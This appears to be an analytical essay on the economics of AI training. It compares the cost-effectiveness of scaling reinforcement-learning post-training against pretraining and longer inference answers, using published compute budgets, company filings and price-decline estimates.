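Ord's ratio can result if points are the sum of a power of RL spending and a power of inference spending. With exponents of one third for RL and two thirds for inference, RL spending should grow as the square root of inference spending, so 100 times the RL goes with 10,000 times the inference. But each tenfold increase in inference would then add 4.6 times as many points as the previous one, while Ord's argument relies on straight lines, where each tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

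The other commenter's prediction also requires more than a difference in slopes, because two log-linear inputs keep constant shares even when their slopes are very different. The shares drift without bound only if the ratio of the gains per tenfold increase keeps changing in one direction, as it does with the two power laws above. It is reasonable to expect this of pretraining, since researchers usually describe its error with power laws, but it is an extra assumption.

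The commenter didn't expect the formula to decide real budgets, because RL can teach skills that a model can't pick up from ordinary text. They expected each kind of training to keep at least 10% to 30% of the compute for as long as it remained useful. Even if the best share for skills that both can teach were 5% RL, a developer might spend 70% on RL to teach the skills that only RL can. This argument drops the assumption of a single score, so the developer has to decide how much each skill is worth, and a slope on a mathematics contest doesn't help with that.

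### What happens when researchers vary the split

Shen and colleagues measured how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL in their chess experiments. For their model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. They then fitted a formula to all their runs and used it to search for the best split at larger budgets. In that search, the best RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

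Their formula is log-linear in RL compute, so log-linear RL returns aren't enough to keep the shares constant. The shares stay constant only if returns to the other input are also log-linear and neither input's slope depends on the amount of the other. In the chess models, the returns to pretraining diminished, and RL's slope grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

The result also depended on how they measured success. With one attempt per puzzle, more RL kept helping. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, RL did little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. Emadi warns about this kind of score in general, because users who get one answer don't benefit from a correct attempt that the system failed to pick.

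RL's best share of compute may rise over some range of budgets and fall over another. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen in a mathematical model with pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on labelled examples) and RL. In that model, RL's best share also depended on the quality of the labels, and was larger when the labels were noisier.

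In this model, RL gives a reward only if every decision in a sequence is correct. With six decisions, a learner that gets each one right half the time earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts, while one that gets each right 90% of the time earns it in 53%. Progress is therefore slow at first, and fine-tuning beforehand shortens this plateau. During the plateau, RL can be poor value even when it is very cheap.

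Neither study includes inference spending in the split, and both use models much simpler than a commercial chatbot. They are better evidence against assuming constant shares than for any particular share.

### Scores with a ceiling

A log-linear score would eventually pass 100%, so the formula can't be literally true. This matters less than it seems to for comparing RL and inference. Emadi points out that stretching or squeezing a score scale without changing the order of scores doesn't change the rate at which one resource can replace another. If accuracy is an S-shaped function of a · log₁₀(R) + b · log₁₀(I), all the break-even limits and shares above still hold. Near the top of the S, an extra dollar of either RL or inference adds fewer points, but both gains shrink by the same proportion.

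This works only if the two inputs share a ceiling. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues ended almost at RL's ceiling, where the slope a and the break-even limit are both close to zero. Inference has its own ceilings, since some models stop improving with longer answers.

The two straight lines in the o1 chart don't prove the formula, because each panel varies only one input, and many formulas produce similar lines when the other input stays fixed. To find the right formula, someone would have to vary both inputs and look for combinations that reach the same score.

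### When the gains don't add up

In the formula, a tenfold increase in inference adds b points regardless of how much RL the model has had. But RL also teaches a model to make use of longer answers, so b depends on R and the gains from the two purchases can't be calculated separately.

In Levi's model, which contains a similar dependence, the share of questions that the system fails falls as a power of the number of attempts. Training makes this decline steeper until it reaches a limit set by how hard the questions are. Before that limit, the best split of a budget puts more into training than the simple balance suggests, because training also raises the value of every later attempt. Past the limit, training no longer has this added benefit. Levi found the same steepening in an image-classification task and in a small language model trained on school mathematics, though the theory covers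 only a linear model with a perfect checker.

If RL works the same way, I/2 is too low a limit for RL when a developer intends to pay for long answers anyway. It may be too high for a developer that can't pay for them and so gets only part of RL's benefit.

### When dollars don't track computing operations

The charts measure compute, while the break-even limits are in dollars. The formulas still hold if the conversion rate between the two is constant. If RL hardware sits idle half the time, every RL operation costs twice as much, but a tenfold increase in operations still costs ten times as many dollars, and R already includes the cost of the idle time. The formulas give wrong results when the rate changes as spending grows. Emadi lists what such a conversion depends on, including the hardware, how fully it is used, how many requests it handles together, and prices. Shen and colleagues also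 note that equal numbers of operations don't mean equal running time in pretraining and RL.

Some RL costs, such as the cost of running graders, aren't part of the main training computation. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses experiments at fixed budgets to answer the question in its title, which partly concerns graders.

A rule that compares final answers takes almost no compute to run. If the grader is itself a trained model, it uses part of the compute budget and leaves less for rollouts and for updating the main model, so two runs with the same total compute can lead to different amounts of learning.

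People also have to write the tasks or label the examples. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) counts the budget for fine-tuning and RL only in labelled examples, on the grounds that labelling dominates the total cost. That premise may not hold for RL on mathematics and code, where programs check the answers, but even a moderate task cost can change the result of the close case in the example.

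Suppose that $40 million of the developer's first $100 million of RL spending went on tasks and graders and $60 million on compute. If the developer can reuse the tasks, increasing compute tenfold costs an extra $540 million instead of $900 million. If it needs ten times as many tasks, and harder ones at twice the price, the extra cost is $1.3 billion, which is more than the $1,081 million for longer answers.

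Prices also change between training and use. In response to Ord, Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If cheaper serving halved the expected inference bill to $250 million, making answers 3.16 times as expensive would add only $541 million. The break-even limit for a tenfold increase in RL would drop from $120 million to $60 million, so a developer already spending $100 million on RL would do better to pay for longer answers.

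## How much has RL training cost beside pretraining?

Whether a company should spend its next dollar on RL depends on how much it has already spent on RL, and most leading companies don't disclose that figure. The main exception Epoch AI found in 2025 was the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, published estimates of RL's cost range from under 4% to about 20% of the cost of pretraining.

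### Three figures for DeepSeek-R1

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,664,000 GPU-hours to pretrain V3, the base model for R1. It used another 119,000 to extend the length of text V3 can handle and 5,000 for post-training. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining cost $5.3 million and all three stages together cost $5.6 million.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three further items at the same price per GPU-hour. DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3, which took 101,000 GPU-hours ($202,000). Creating data for fine-tuning took 5,000 hours ($10,000), and training R1 itself took 41,000 ($82,000). The total is $294,000, or 5.5% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek disclosed these costs in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of its paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in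 Landmark Paper* reported them as coming on top of "$6 million or so" for the base model, which is the $5.6 million rounded up.

Khatri and colleagues give a lower share, 3.75% of pretraining compute, because they count only R1-Zero. Their figure matches 100,000 GPU-hours of RL divided by 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pretraining, so it is a share of chip time, not of arithmetic operations.

The 20% is an estimate that Epoch AI made before DeepSeek published its costs. Epoch AI took the number of training steps (about 8,000) and the average rollout length (about 4,000 tokens) from charts in the original R1 paper. The paper did not give the number of rollouts per step, so Epoch AI used the figure from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each. The resulting estimate was about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of V3's pretraining, at a cost of around $1 million.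 Epoch AI called the batch size its biggest source of uncertainty and thought it was equally likely to be too high or too low. The total that DeepSeek later disclosed was less than a third of the estimate.

The batch may have been much smaller than Epoch AI guessed. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes training steps with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts instead of 65,536, though it may describe a different run. If R1-Zero used that batch size, Epoch AI's formula gives only about 0.15% of V3's pretraining operations, while R1-Zero took 3.8% as many GPU-hours. RL would then have done about a twenty-fifth as much arithmetic per GPU-hour as pretraining. Epoch AI considered even a fivefold drop unrealistic, so the smaller batch is doubtful too. GPU-hours are the better measure for calculating gain per dollar because they include idle time.

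### Other budgets, up to late 2026

Epoch AI also estimated RL's share for two models from other companies. Nvidia reported 140,000 GPU-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at under 1% of the cost of pretraining the original base model. RL for R1-Zero and R1 together took nearly the same time, 142,000 GPU-hours, on a slightly different chip. R1's share is larger mostly because pretraining V3 took less than a tenth of the operations used to pretrain Nvidia's base model.

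Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less. Its RL stage had 90 steps, with 8 rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. At roughly 10,000 tokens a rollout, that is about 460 million tokens and under 0.01% of pretraining compute. But Nvidia and Microsoft had both first fine-tuned their models on worked examples of reasoning, many of which came from other companies' reasoning models (R1 for Nvidia and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft). Their small RL budgets therefore depended partly on RL that other companies had already done.

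For American companies, the best clue from early 2025 is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which Anthropic's head, Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough for huge gains. He also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. For a $30 million base model, that increase in RL spending raises the total training cost by 3%. Amodei expected companies to scale RL spending quickly to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

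xAI appears to have used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining in Grok 4, which it launched in July 2025. This is Ord's reading of a chart in the launch video, which shows the compute for each stage but has no numbers. In October 2025 he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. He had no budgets from those companies to check this against, and his judgment is now a year old.

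A newer and much firmer figure comes from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi. It puts the cost of RL at $2.6 million for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. It also plots scores against cumulative RL cost in dollars, which OpenAI left off its o1 chart. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development tasks, Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash from 48.7 to 65.7. Averaged over the whole run, that is about 5 points per million dollars for Pro and 19 for Flash, though the gain from the last dollar was probably smaller.

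A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses on that token. Xiaomi's Pro has 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion pretraining tokens, and Flash has 15 billion and 48 trillion. If Xiaomi paid as much per operation as DeepSeek did for V3, pretraining cost about $12 million for Pro and $7 million for Flash. RL would then have cost about 21% as much as pretraining for Pro and 13% for Flash. These estimates are rough, since the percentages would double if newer chips halved the price of an operation. They also leave out an intermediate training stage and the parts of the models that handle images and sound.

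| Model | Year | RL cost | Share of pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | under 10²⁰ operations | under 0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | 140,000 GPU-hours | under 1% | Epoch AI |
| Unnamed models in Amodei's remark | 2025 | $0.1 million to $1 million | not given | Amodei |
| R1-Zero | 2025 | $202,000 | 3.8% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| R1 in total | 2025 | $294,000 | 5.5% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
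| R1, estimate before disclosure | 2025 | about $1 million | about 20% | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | not given | about 100% | Ord, from xAI's chart |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 2026 | $0.9 million | roughly 13% | cost from *MiMo-V2.6*, share estimated above |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | $2.6 million | roughly 21% | cost from *MiMo-V2.6*, share estimated above |

The RL budget is also becoming harder to define. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, with its own fine-tuning and RL. A single model then learns from all the experts by writing its own answers and moving closer to what they would have written. RL's share of the training cost depends on whether this final merging stage is counted along with the experts' RL.

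### What does a tenfold step do to the total?

If pretraining costs 1 and RL costs r, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost from 1 + r to 1 + 10r. The table also gives the cost per test point, first with Ord's gain of 15 points per tenfold increase and then with twice that gain.

| RL before the step | Total training cost | Total multiplied by | Cost of one point, at 15 per step | Cost of one point, at 30 per step |
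|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.6% of pretraining | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 | 6% | 3% |
| 100% | 2 to 11 | 5.5 | 60% | 30% |
| 1,000% | 11 to 101 | 9.2 | 600% | 300% |

The first three columns don't depend on the slope of the RL curve. Doubling the slope halves the cost of a point in every row, but a point still costs 100 times as much at parity as it did at 1%, so the sudden jump in cost around parity would happen however well RL scaled. A tenfold increase in pretraining has never been as cheap as a tenfold increase in RL was when RL was small. When RL is 1% of pretraining, ten times the pretraining multiplies the total by 9.9.

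Ord bases his conclusion that RL had been a good deal on the first row. He supposes that the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. For that 9% increase, OpenAI got an improvement that would otherwise have needed about three times as many reasoning tokens per answer. Ord describes the early gains as effectively free.

Ord assumes that RL started at 1% of pretraining. R1 provides a rough check because it performed about as well as o1. At V3's price per operation, Ord's 10²⁵ operations for frontier pretraining would cost about $16 million, and the $284,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero and R1 would be just under 2% of that. The share might be somewhat higher because a larger base model would also make each rollout more expensive. Even if RL started at 5% of pretraining, increasing RL tenfold would raise the combined total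 by only 43%.

Ord estimates that by October 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled. He says another millionfold increase would multiply that total by 1,000,000. If RL starts out costing as much as pretraining, the factor is about 500,000, because only the RL half of the total grows, but no company could pay for either increase.

### When does another dollar of pretraining beat another dollar of RL?

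A developer planning its next model can also spend the money on pretraining. By the balance rule, the next dollar adds more in RL than in pretraining as long as the ratio of RL spending to pretraining spending is below the ratio of their slopes. Ord's conversions make RL's slope a third of pretraining's, so the next dollar adds more in RL until RL spending reaches a third of pretraining spending. If the commenter Jacob's guess is right, that limit is between a half and two thirds.

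By Ord's ratio, increasing RL tenfold gives the same gain as increasing pretraining 2.15 times. If RL starts at a fraction r of the cost of pretraining, the RL increase adds 9r times the original pretraining cost, while the pretraining increase adds 1.15 times that cost. RL is therefore cheaper only if r starts below 13%, a lower limit than for smaller increases.

| Orders of magnitude of RL per order of pretraining | Next dollar favours RL until RL reaches | A tenfold RL step is cheaper if RL starts below |
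|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ord) | 33% of pretraining | 13% |
| 2 (Jacob, upper guess) | 50% | 24% |
| 1.5 (Jacob, lower guess) | 67% | 40% |

R1's RL cost about 5% as much as its pretraining, which was below every limit in the table. On Ord's ratio, another dollar of RL would have added roughly six times as much as another dollar of pretraining. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at an estimated 21%, was also below all the limits for the next dollar. A further tenfold increase in its RL would be poor value on Ord's ratio, slightly cheaper than pretraining on Jacob's upper guess, and clearly cheaper on his lower one. These ratios come from OpenAI's mathematics scores and from board games, so they may not apply well to a Chinese coding model, and the 21% estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

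The calculation also makes pretraining look better than it should, because part of a larger pretraining budget normally goes into a larger model, which makes every RL rollout more expensive. Xiaomi spent 2.9 times as much on RL for its larger model as for its smaller one, and the larger model has 2.8 times as many active parameters.

Extra pretraining can also make RL work better, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. At small budgets, extra RL could not make up for a weaker starting model. In the best runs of one of their models, RL reached 32% of compute, or just under half as much as pretraining used. That falls between the limits that follow from Ord's ratio and from Jacob's lower guess. The chess models were tiny, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

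### Is a developer at parity spending too much on RL?

xAI's chart puts Grok 4 above every limit in the table. If those slopes applied to it, xAI spent too much on RL, but parity would have been a small mistake. On Ord's ratio, a developer with equal budgets should move half of its RL money to pretraining. With 15 points per tenfold increase in RL, the move would add about 3 points. On Jacob's ratios it would add between 0.3 and 1 point. A company could reasonably accept losses of that size to learn how RL behaves at scale.

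Another tenfold increase in RL would be a much worse mistake. The developer would then be spending ten times as much on RL as on pretraining, and dividing the same total optimally between the two would give scores 13 to 33 points higher, on tests hard enough that scores could still rise that much.

Equal spending on RL and pretraining might also have been the right choice because RL's slope had improved. Equal spending is best only if RL's slope is as steep as pretraining's. Epoch AI thinks a better recipe could double RL's slope. If xAI's recipe did so relative to OpenAI's for o1, RL would be as steep as pretraining on Jacob's ratios, but only two thirds as steep on Ord's. Weaker returns to pretraining would also narrow the gap, and Ord writes that pretraining scaling "had stalled" before RL took over.

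Or RL may teach skills that pretraining can't, as a commenter under Ord's essay argued. Shen and colleagues offer some support for this. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made their models choose correct moves they already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. *MiMo-V2.6* gives evidence that what a model learns in RL can carry over to new settings. Xiaomi trained with several harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and runs commands, and tested with three it had kept out of training. The average success rate with those three rose from about 50% to 66%.

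Neither result shows that pretraining on suitable material couldn't have taught the same things. The skills explanation is still the most plausible reason to go well beyond parity, because the other two depend on slopes that nobody has published for models of this size. Grok 4's budget alone can't show which reason applied, because parity costs so little that a developer could have ended up there for any of them, or because it had the chips.

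### What do these figures leave out?

Nearly all the figures above cover only the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek first tried its method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using other chips, and the $294,000 doesn't include those trials. This extra spending can be large, since the largest run in the study by Khatri and colleagues used less than a quarter of the project's GPU-hours. That project was meant to compare methods, so a company that has already settled on a method should need fewer experiments.

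Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. All the GPU-hours in R1's cost table would keep that many chips busy for three hours. He says companies use the rest of their chips for research, larger models that are not ready, and runs that need more than one try. But pretraining also needs experiments and repeated runs. If these raise the cost of both stages by the same factor, RL's share stays the same.

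Interruptions also add to the cost. Xiaomi had to restart its runs after chip memory errors, a software failure in the cluster that ran the cybersecurity tasks, and a network fault that cut off the grader. In another run of Pro, the component that assigns tokens to different parts of the model drifted during the first 20 steps, until 22% of those parts in the layer Xiaomi monitored were receiving almost no tokens. Xiaomi fixed this by freezing the component.

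Xiaomi's figure already includes the cost of graders. They made up 12.7% of Pro's RL cost, or about $330,000, while rollouts made up 43.8% and updating the model 43.5%. Xiaomi used a trained model to inspect code and rank solutions that had passed the tests.

The tasks are harder to price. Xiaomi took coding tasks from public repositories, its own employees' requests and licensed suppliers, and had AI agents write others. For each coding task, an agent made four attempts and a second agent checked whether the tests had scored them fairly. This check alone takes a quarter as many attempts as one round of training on the task, in which the model makes 16. Xiaomi also paid to check tasks it then threw away. Another agent searched the prepared environments for ways to cheat, and Xiaomi kept cleaning them up until this agent found none.

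Building a task can cost more than the compute used to train on it if the model practises on it only a few times. Pro trained on 1,568 tasks per step, and Xiaomi's timeline of the run covers 30 steps. As a rough estimate, RL compute cost $55 each time the model practised on a task if that was the whole run, and less if the run was longer. At $55, building a $500 task would cost about nine times as much as the compute if the model practised on it once, and slightly less than the compute if it practised ten times. The developer can also reuse the task for its next model if it is still hard enough.

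*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats environments, tasks and recorded attempts as separate items in one budget. According to its fitted curves, a tenfold larger budget should go with a model only 1.8 times as large, because variety in the data helps more than size. It reports that open projects commonly do almost the reverse, spending nearly all their money on more attempts at a small number of tasks in few environments. A developer following the paper's advice would have to buy new environments with each tenfold increase, so spending on environments would grow along with compute.

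## When does one more round of RL cost less than longer answers for every user?

A developer pays for a round of RL once but pays for longer answers on every query, so the round of RL costs less only if the model is used heavily enough.

Suppose a developer can raise RL spending from $10 million to $100 million, or get the same gain on Ord's slopes by making every answer 3.16 times as long. An answer that used to cost one cent then costs 3.16 cents. Dividing the $90 million for RL by the extra 2.16 cents gives about 4.2 billion questions. If users ask fewer than that, longer answers are cheaper, and if they ask more, RL is. (The calculation assumes that RL doesn't itself make answers longer.)

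If the model only ever gets one million questions, all of them hard and costing $1 each to answer, longer answers add $2.16 million in total. The RL step still costs $90 million, about 42 times as much.

If each of those million questions cost $100, perhaps because an AI agent worked on it for hours, longer answers would add $216 million and RL would be cheaper again. This RL step breaks even when the total bill before lengthening the answers is $42 million, whatever a single question costs. At one cent each, that is 4.2 billion questions.

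### How much do companies spend on answering questions?

Ord writes that frontier developers already spend more on deploying their models than they did on training them. Estimates for OpenAI in 2024 support this if training means only the final runs behind its released models, but not if it includes all compute for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, about a third of the $5 billion it spent on R&D compute. R&D compute also covers experiments, generating training data, and training models that the company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs at 9.6% of the R&D total, or about $480 million, so inference cost nearly four times as much as those runs.

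Denain and Wu also found low shares at MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%), two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent slightly more on inference than on final runs, while Z.ai spent less.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the prospectus the company published that October. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of that, or 27%, down from 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use took up to $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

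| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Inference per dollar of R&D compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.36 | press reports and projections |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $19.2 billion, including salaries | $7.5 billion (cost of revenue) | $0.39 | leaked audited accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.66 | press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | up to $3.0 billion | up to $0.51 | prospectus, split partly estimated |
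| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $0.27 | listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $0.05 | listing documents |

The 2025 OpenAI figures come from the company's unpublished audited accounts. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), the journalist Ed Zitron shared them with the Financial Times, and people familiar with the matter confirmed them. TechSpot gives the breakdown used in the table. Cost of revenue is only a rough measure of inference spending. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, and they suspect that the company counted the cost of answering free users as marketing for at least part of the year.

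Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion. The figure in Anthropic's prospectus is about 8% higher, at $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That difference is small here because a tenfold increase in RL compute changes costs by far more. But the prospectus doesn't separate RL from other training, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it already spends on RL.

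### How long does a round of RL take to pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference during the 127 days in 2025 when GPT-5 was its flagship model. The estimate covers all of OpenAI's products, because the company doesn't report costs by model. The table compares payback times at that rate of spending with those at the 2024 rate.

| RL spending | Extra cost of RL | Questions at one cent each to break even | Inference bill to break even | Payback at OpenAI's 2024 rate | Payback at the GPT-5 rate |
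|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 4.2 billion | $42 million | 8 days | 1 day |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 42 billion | $416 million | 12 weeks | 13 days |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | 416 billion | $4.2 billion | 2.3 years | 132 days |

In the top row, RL looks well worth the money even without the spending figures. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in late 2025. If each had asked a single one-cent question a week, they would have reached 4.2 billion questions in under five weeks. In the bottom row, RL would have taken five days longer to pay for itself than GPT-5 lasted as the flagship, but that difference is well within the error of the estimates.

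These times assume that the developer would otherwise lengthen every answer. It could instead lengthen only its answers to hard questions, since someone asking for a pancake recipe gains little from extra thinking. If the answers worth lengthening make up only a tenth of the inference bill, payback takes ten times as long. At the GPT-5 rate, payback would take 13 days for the first step, just over four months for the second, and 3.6 years for the third.

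Experiments also add to the cost of RL. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If the same share applied to an RL step, the $90 million step would cost about $940 million with experiments included, and at the GPT-5 rate it would take two weeks to pay back instead of one day. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because much of a company's research also serves other models.

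OpenAI's budgets have grown since then. The Decoder reports that it planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, and the investor-data site Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. Over a year of inference spending at that level, a tenfold increase in RL costs less than making every answer 3.16 times as long if RL spending starts below about $3.4 billion. An increase from $3.4 billion would cost around $30 billion, nearly the whole training budget, so on Ord's slopes almost any tenfold increase that OpenAI could have afforded in 2026 would have cost less than longer answers for every user. If the gain lasted only four months, the limit on starting RL spending would fall to about $1.1 billion.

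### Will users pay for longer answers?

Ord points out that inference costs grow with how long a model stays in use, how many people use it, and how much each person uses it. A company that makes each answer 100 times as expensive therefore needs users to pay about 100 times as much per question, unless its other costs fall.

Ord doubts that most consumers would pay for much more inference. A $20 monthly subscription costs a little under $1 a day. He thinks ordinary consumers might pay at most about $10 a day in the near future, or $3,650 a year, which is more than they spend on their computer and phone. He can imagine $30 a day, about the cost of owning a car, but only if people used AI much more than they do now. He estimates that matching a GPT-sized jump through inference alone takes 1,000 times the compute, or about $1,000 a day.

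If the subscription price rises in proportion to the cost of answers, a move from $1 to $10 pays for two 3.16-fold increases in answer length. After that, the company has to wait for answers to get cheaper. Ord expects efficiency to improve about 3.16-fold a year, so the remaining factor of 100 would take four years.

Longer answers are harder to fund for free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for about $4 billion of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Making their answers 3.16 times as long would have added about $8.6 billion, when the company's revenue that year was about $13 billion. OpenAI has since started selling advertisements, but according to Sacra these were bringing in only $1 billion a year as of August 2026.

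A commenter replied to Ord that RL lets models take on longer and more complex tasks, which people will gladly pay more for. A company that would pay a programmer $500 for a job may not care whether the model's work costs $1 or $3. Ord accepted that users might pay much more per question for coding and some other professional work, but he remained sceptical. He thinks developers have paid for past scaling mainly by finding more users and more uses.

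Anthropic's business customers have been willing to spend more in total. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900% in September 2026, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900, including those who cut back or left. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 the year before. About 250 spent $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

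But these figures measure total spending, and a customer can spend nine times as much by asking nine times as many questions at the old price. That would fit Ord's account as well as the commenter's. Telling the two accounts apart would require data on what the same customers paid per task as the tasks got longer, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Some businesses are also pushing back against their AI bills, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), which quotes someone who considers some open-source models just as good "without the price tag". In September, Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because of a lower price, according to Tom's Hardware. Sellers don't usually cut prices when customers are eager to pay more, although Anthropic may have wanted to win customers from its competitors. Its revenue still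 rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

A company can also choose the option that costs more overall because customers will pay for it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. If customers pay by the token at a markup like that, longer answers earn the company money, while an equal gain from RL earns more only if it attracts customers or supports a higher price. The company has a much stronger reason to prefer RL for free users and subscribers, who don't pay for the extra tokens.

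### How quickly do answers get cheaper?

Epoch AI replies to Ord that the burden of inference may be temporary. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Over eight months, that is a rate of about fivefold a year, at the low end of the 5 to 10 times that Epoch AI gives as the general trend.

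Some of this comes from better chips and serving software, and some from training models to reason more concisely. Developers also use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning. Epoch AI warns that distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so prices for a fixed benchmark score may exaggerate the savings on real work. It also expects that models below some size won't be able to handle complicated tasks, however well developers distil them.

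Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time, and compared models with similar scores between April 2024 and November 2025. The agreement isn't fully independent, since their scores and token counts came from Epoch AI. Their range also covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Including all models almost halved the yearly factor. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

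In an analysis of only openly available models that removes the effect of cheaper hardware, better algorithms account for roughly a factor of three a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses that analysis's estimate for the science questions, 3.22, which has a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, so even this part of the decline is quite uncertain.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly. He estimated how list prices per token relate to capability across the models on sale, and measured how that relationship changed from January 2025 to July 2026. At constant quality, prices fell about 40% a year (interval 10% to 59%), or by a factor of 1.7. They didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

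Zhu's index describes the whole market, whereas Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest ways to reach a given score, so both can be right. A buyer who always switches to the best offer saves more than the market average. Zhu's index also leaves out savings from shorter answers, because it measures price per token. He tried to measure the price per completed task too, but couldn't establish a decline. He had only one set of token counts, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models, each the cheapest at its level, that Emberson and Roodman (2026) used to estimate a thirteenfold fall per year. He therefore doesn't treat his result as evidence against theirs.

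These are all prices for capability that already exists. For users who always want the newest frontier model, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Ord's concern is mostly about them, while Epoch AI's answer applies to people who can wait. Total bills have also grown, because increased use has outweighed the savings. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025.

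### Cheaper answers also make RL cheaper

Improvements that cut the cost of answers also cut the cost of RL, because they make rollouts cheaper. If a new chip halves the cost of all computation, the $90 million RL step costs $45 million and the longer answer costs an extra 1.08 cents instead of 2.16, so the break-even is still 4.2 billion questions.

A shortage of chips has a similar effect. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as one shared resource and that demand exceeds supply, so a chip used for rollouts or longer answers can't serve another customer. RL has a small advantage because a company can choose when to run it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice in 2025, when demand for its services, including ChatGPT, exceeded expectations.

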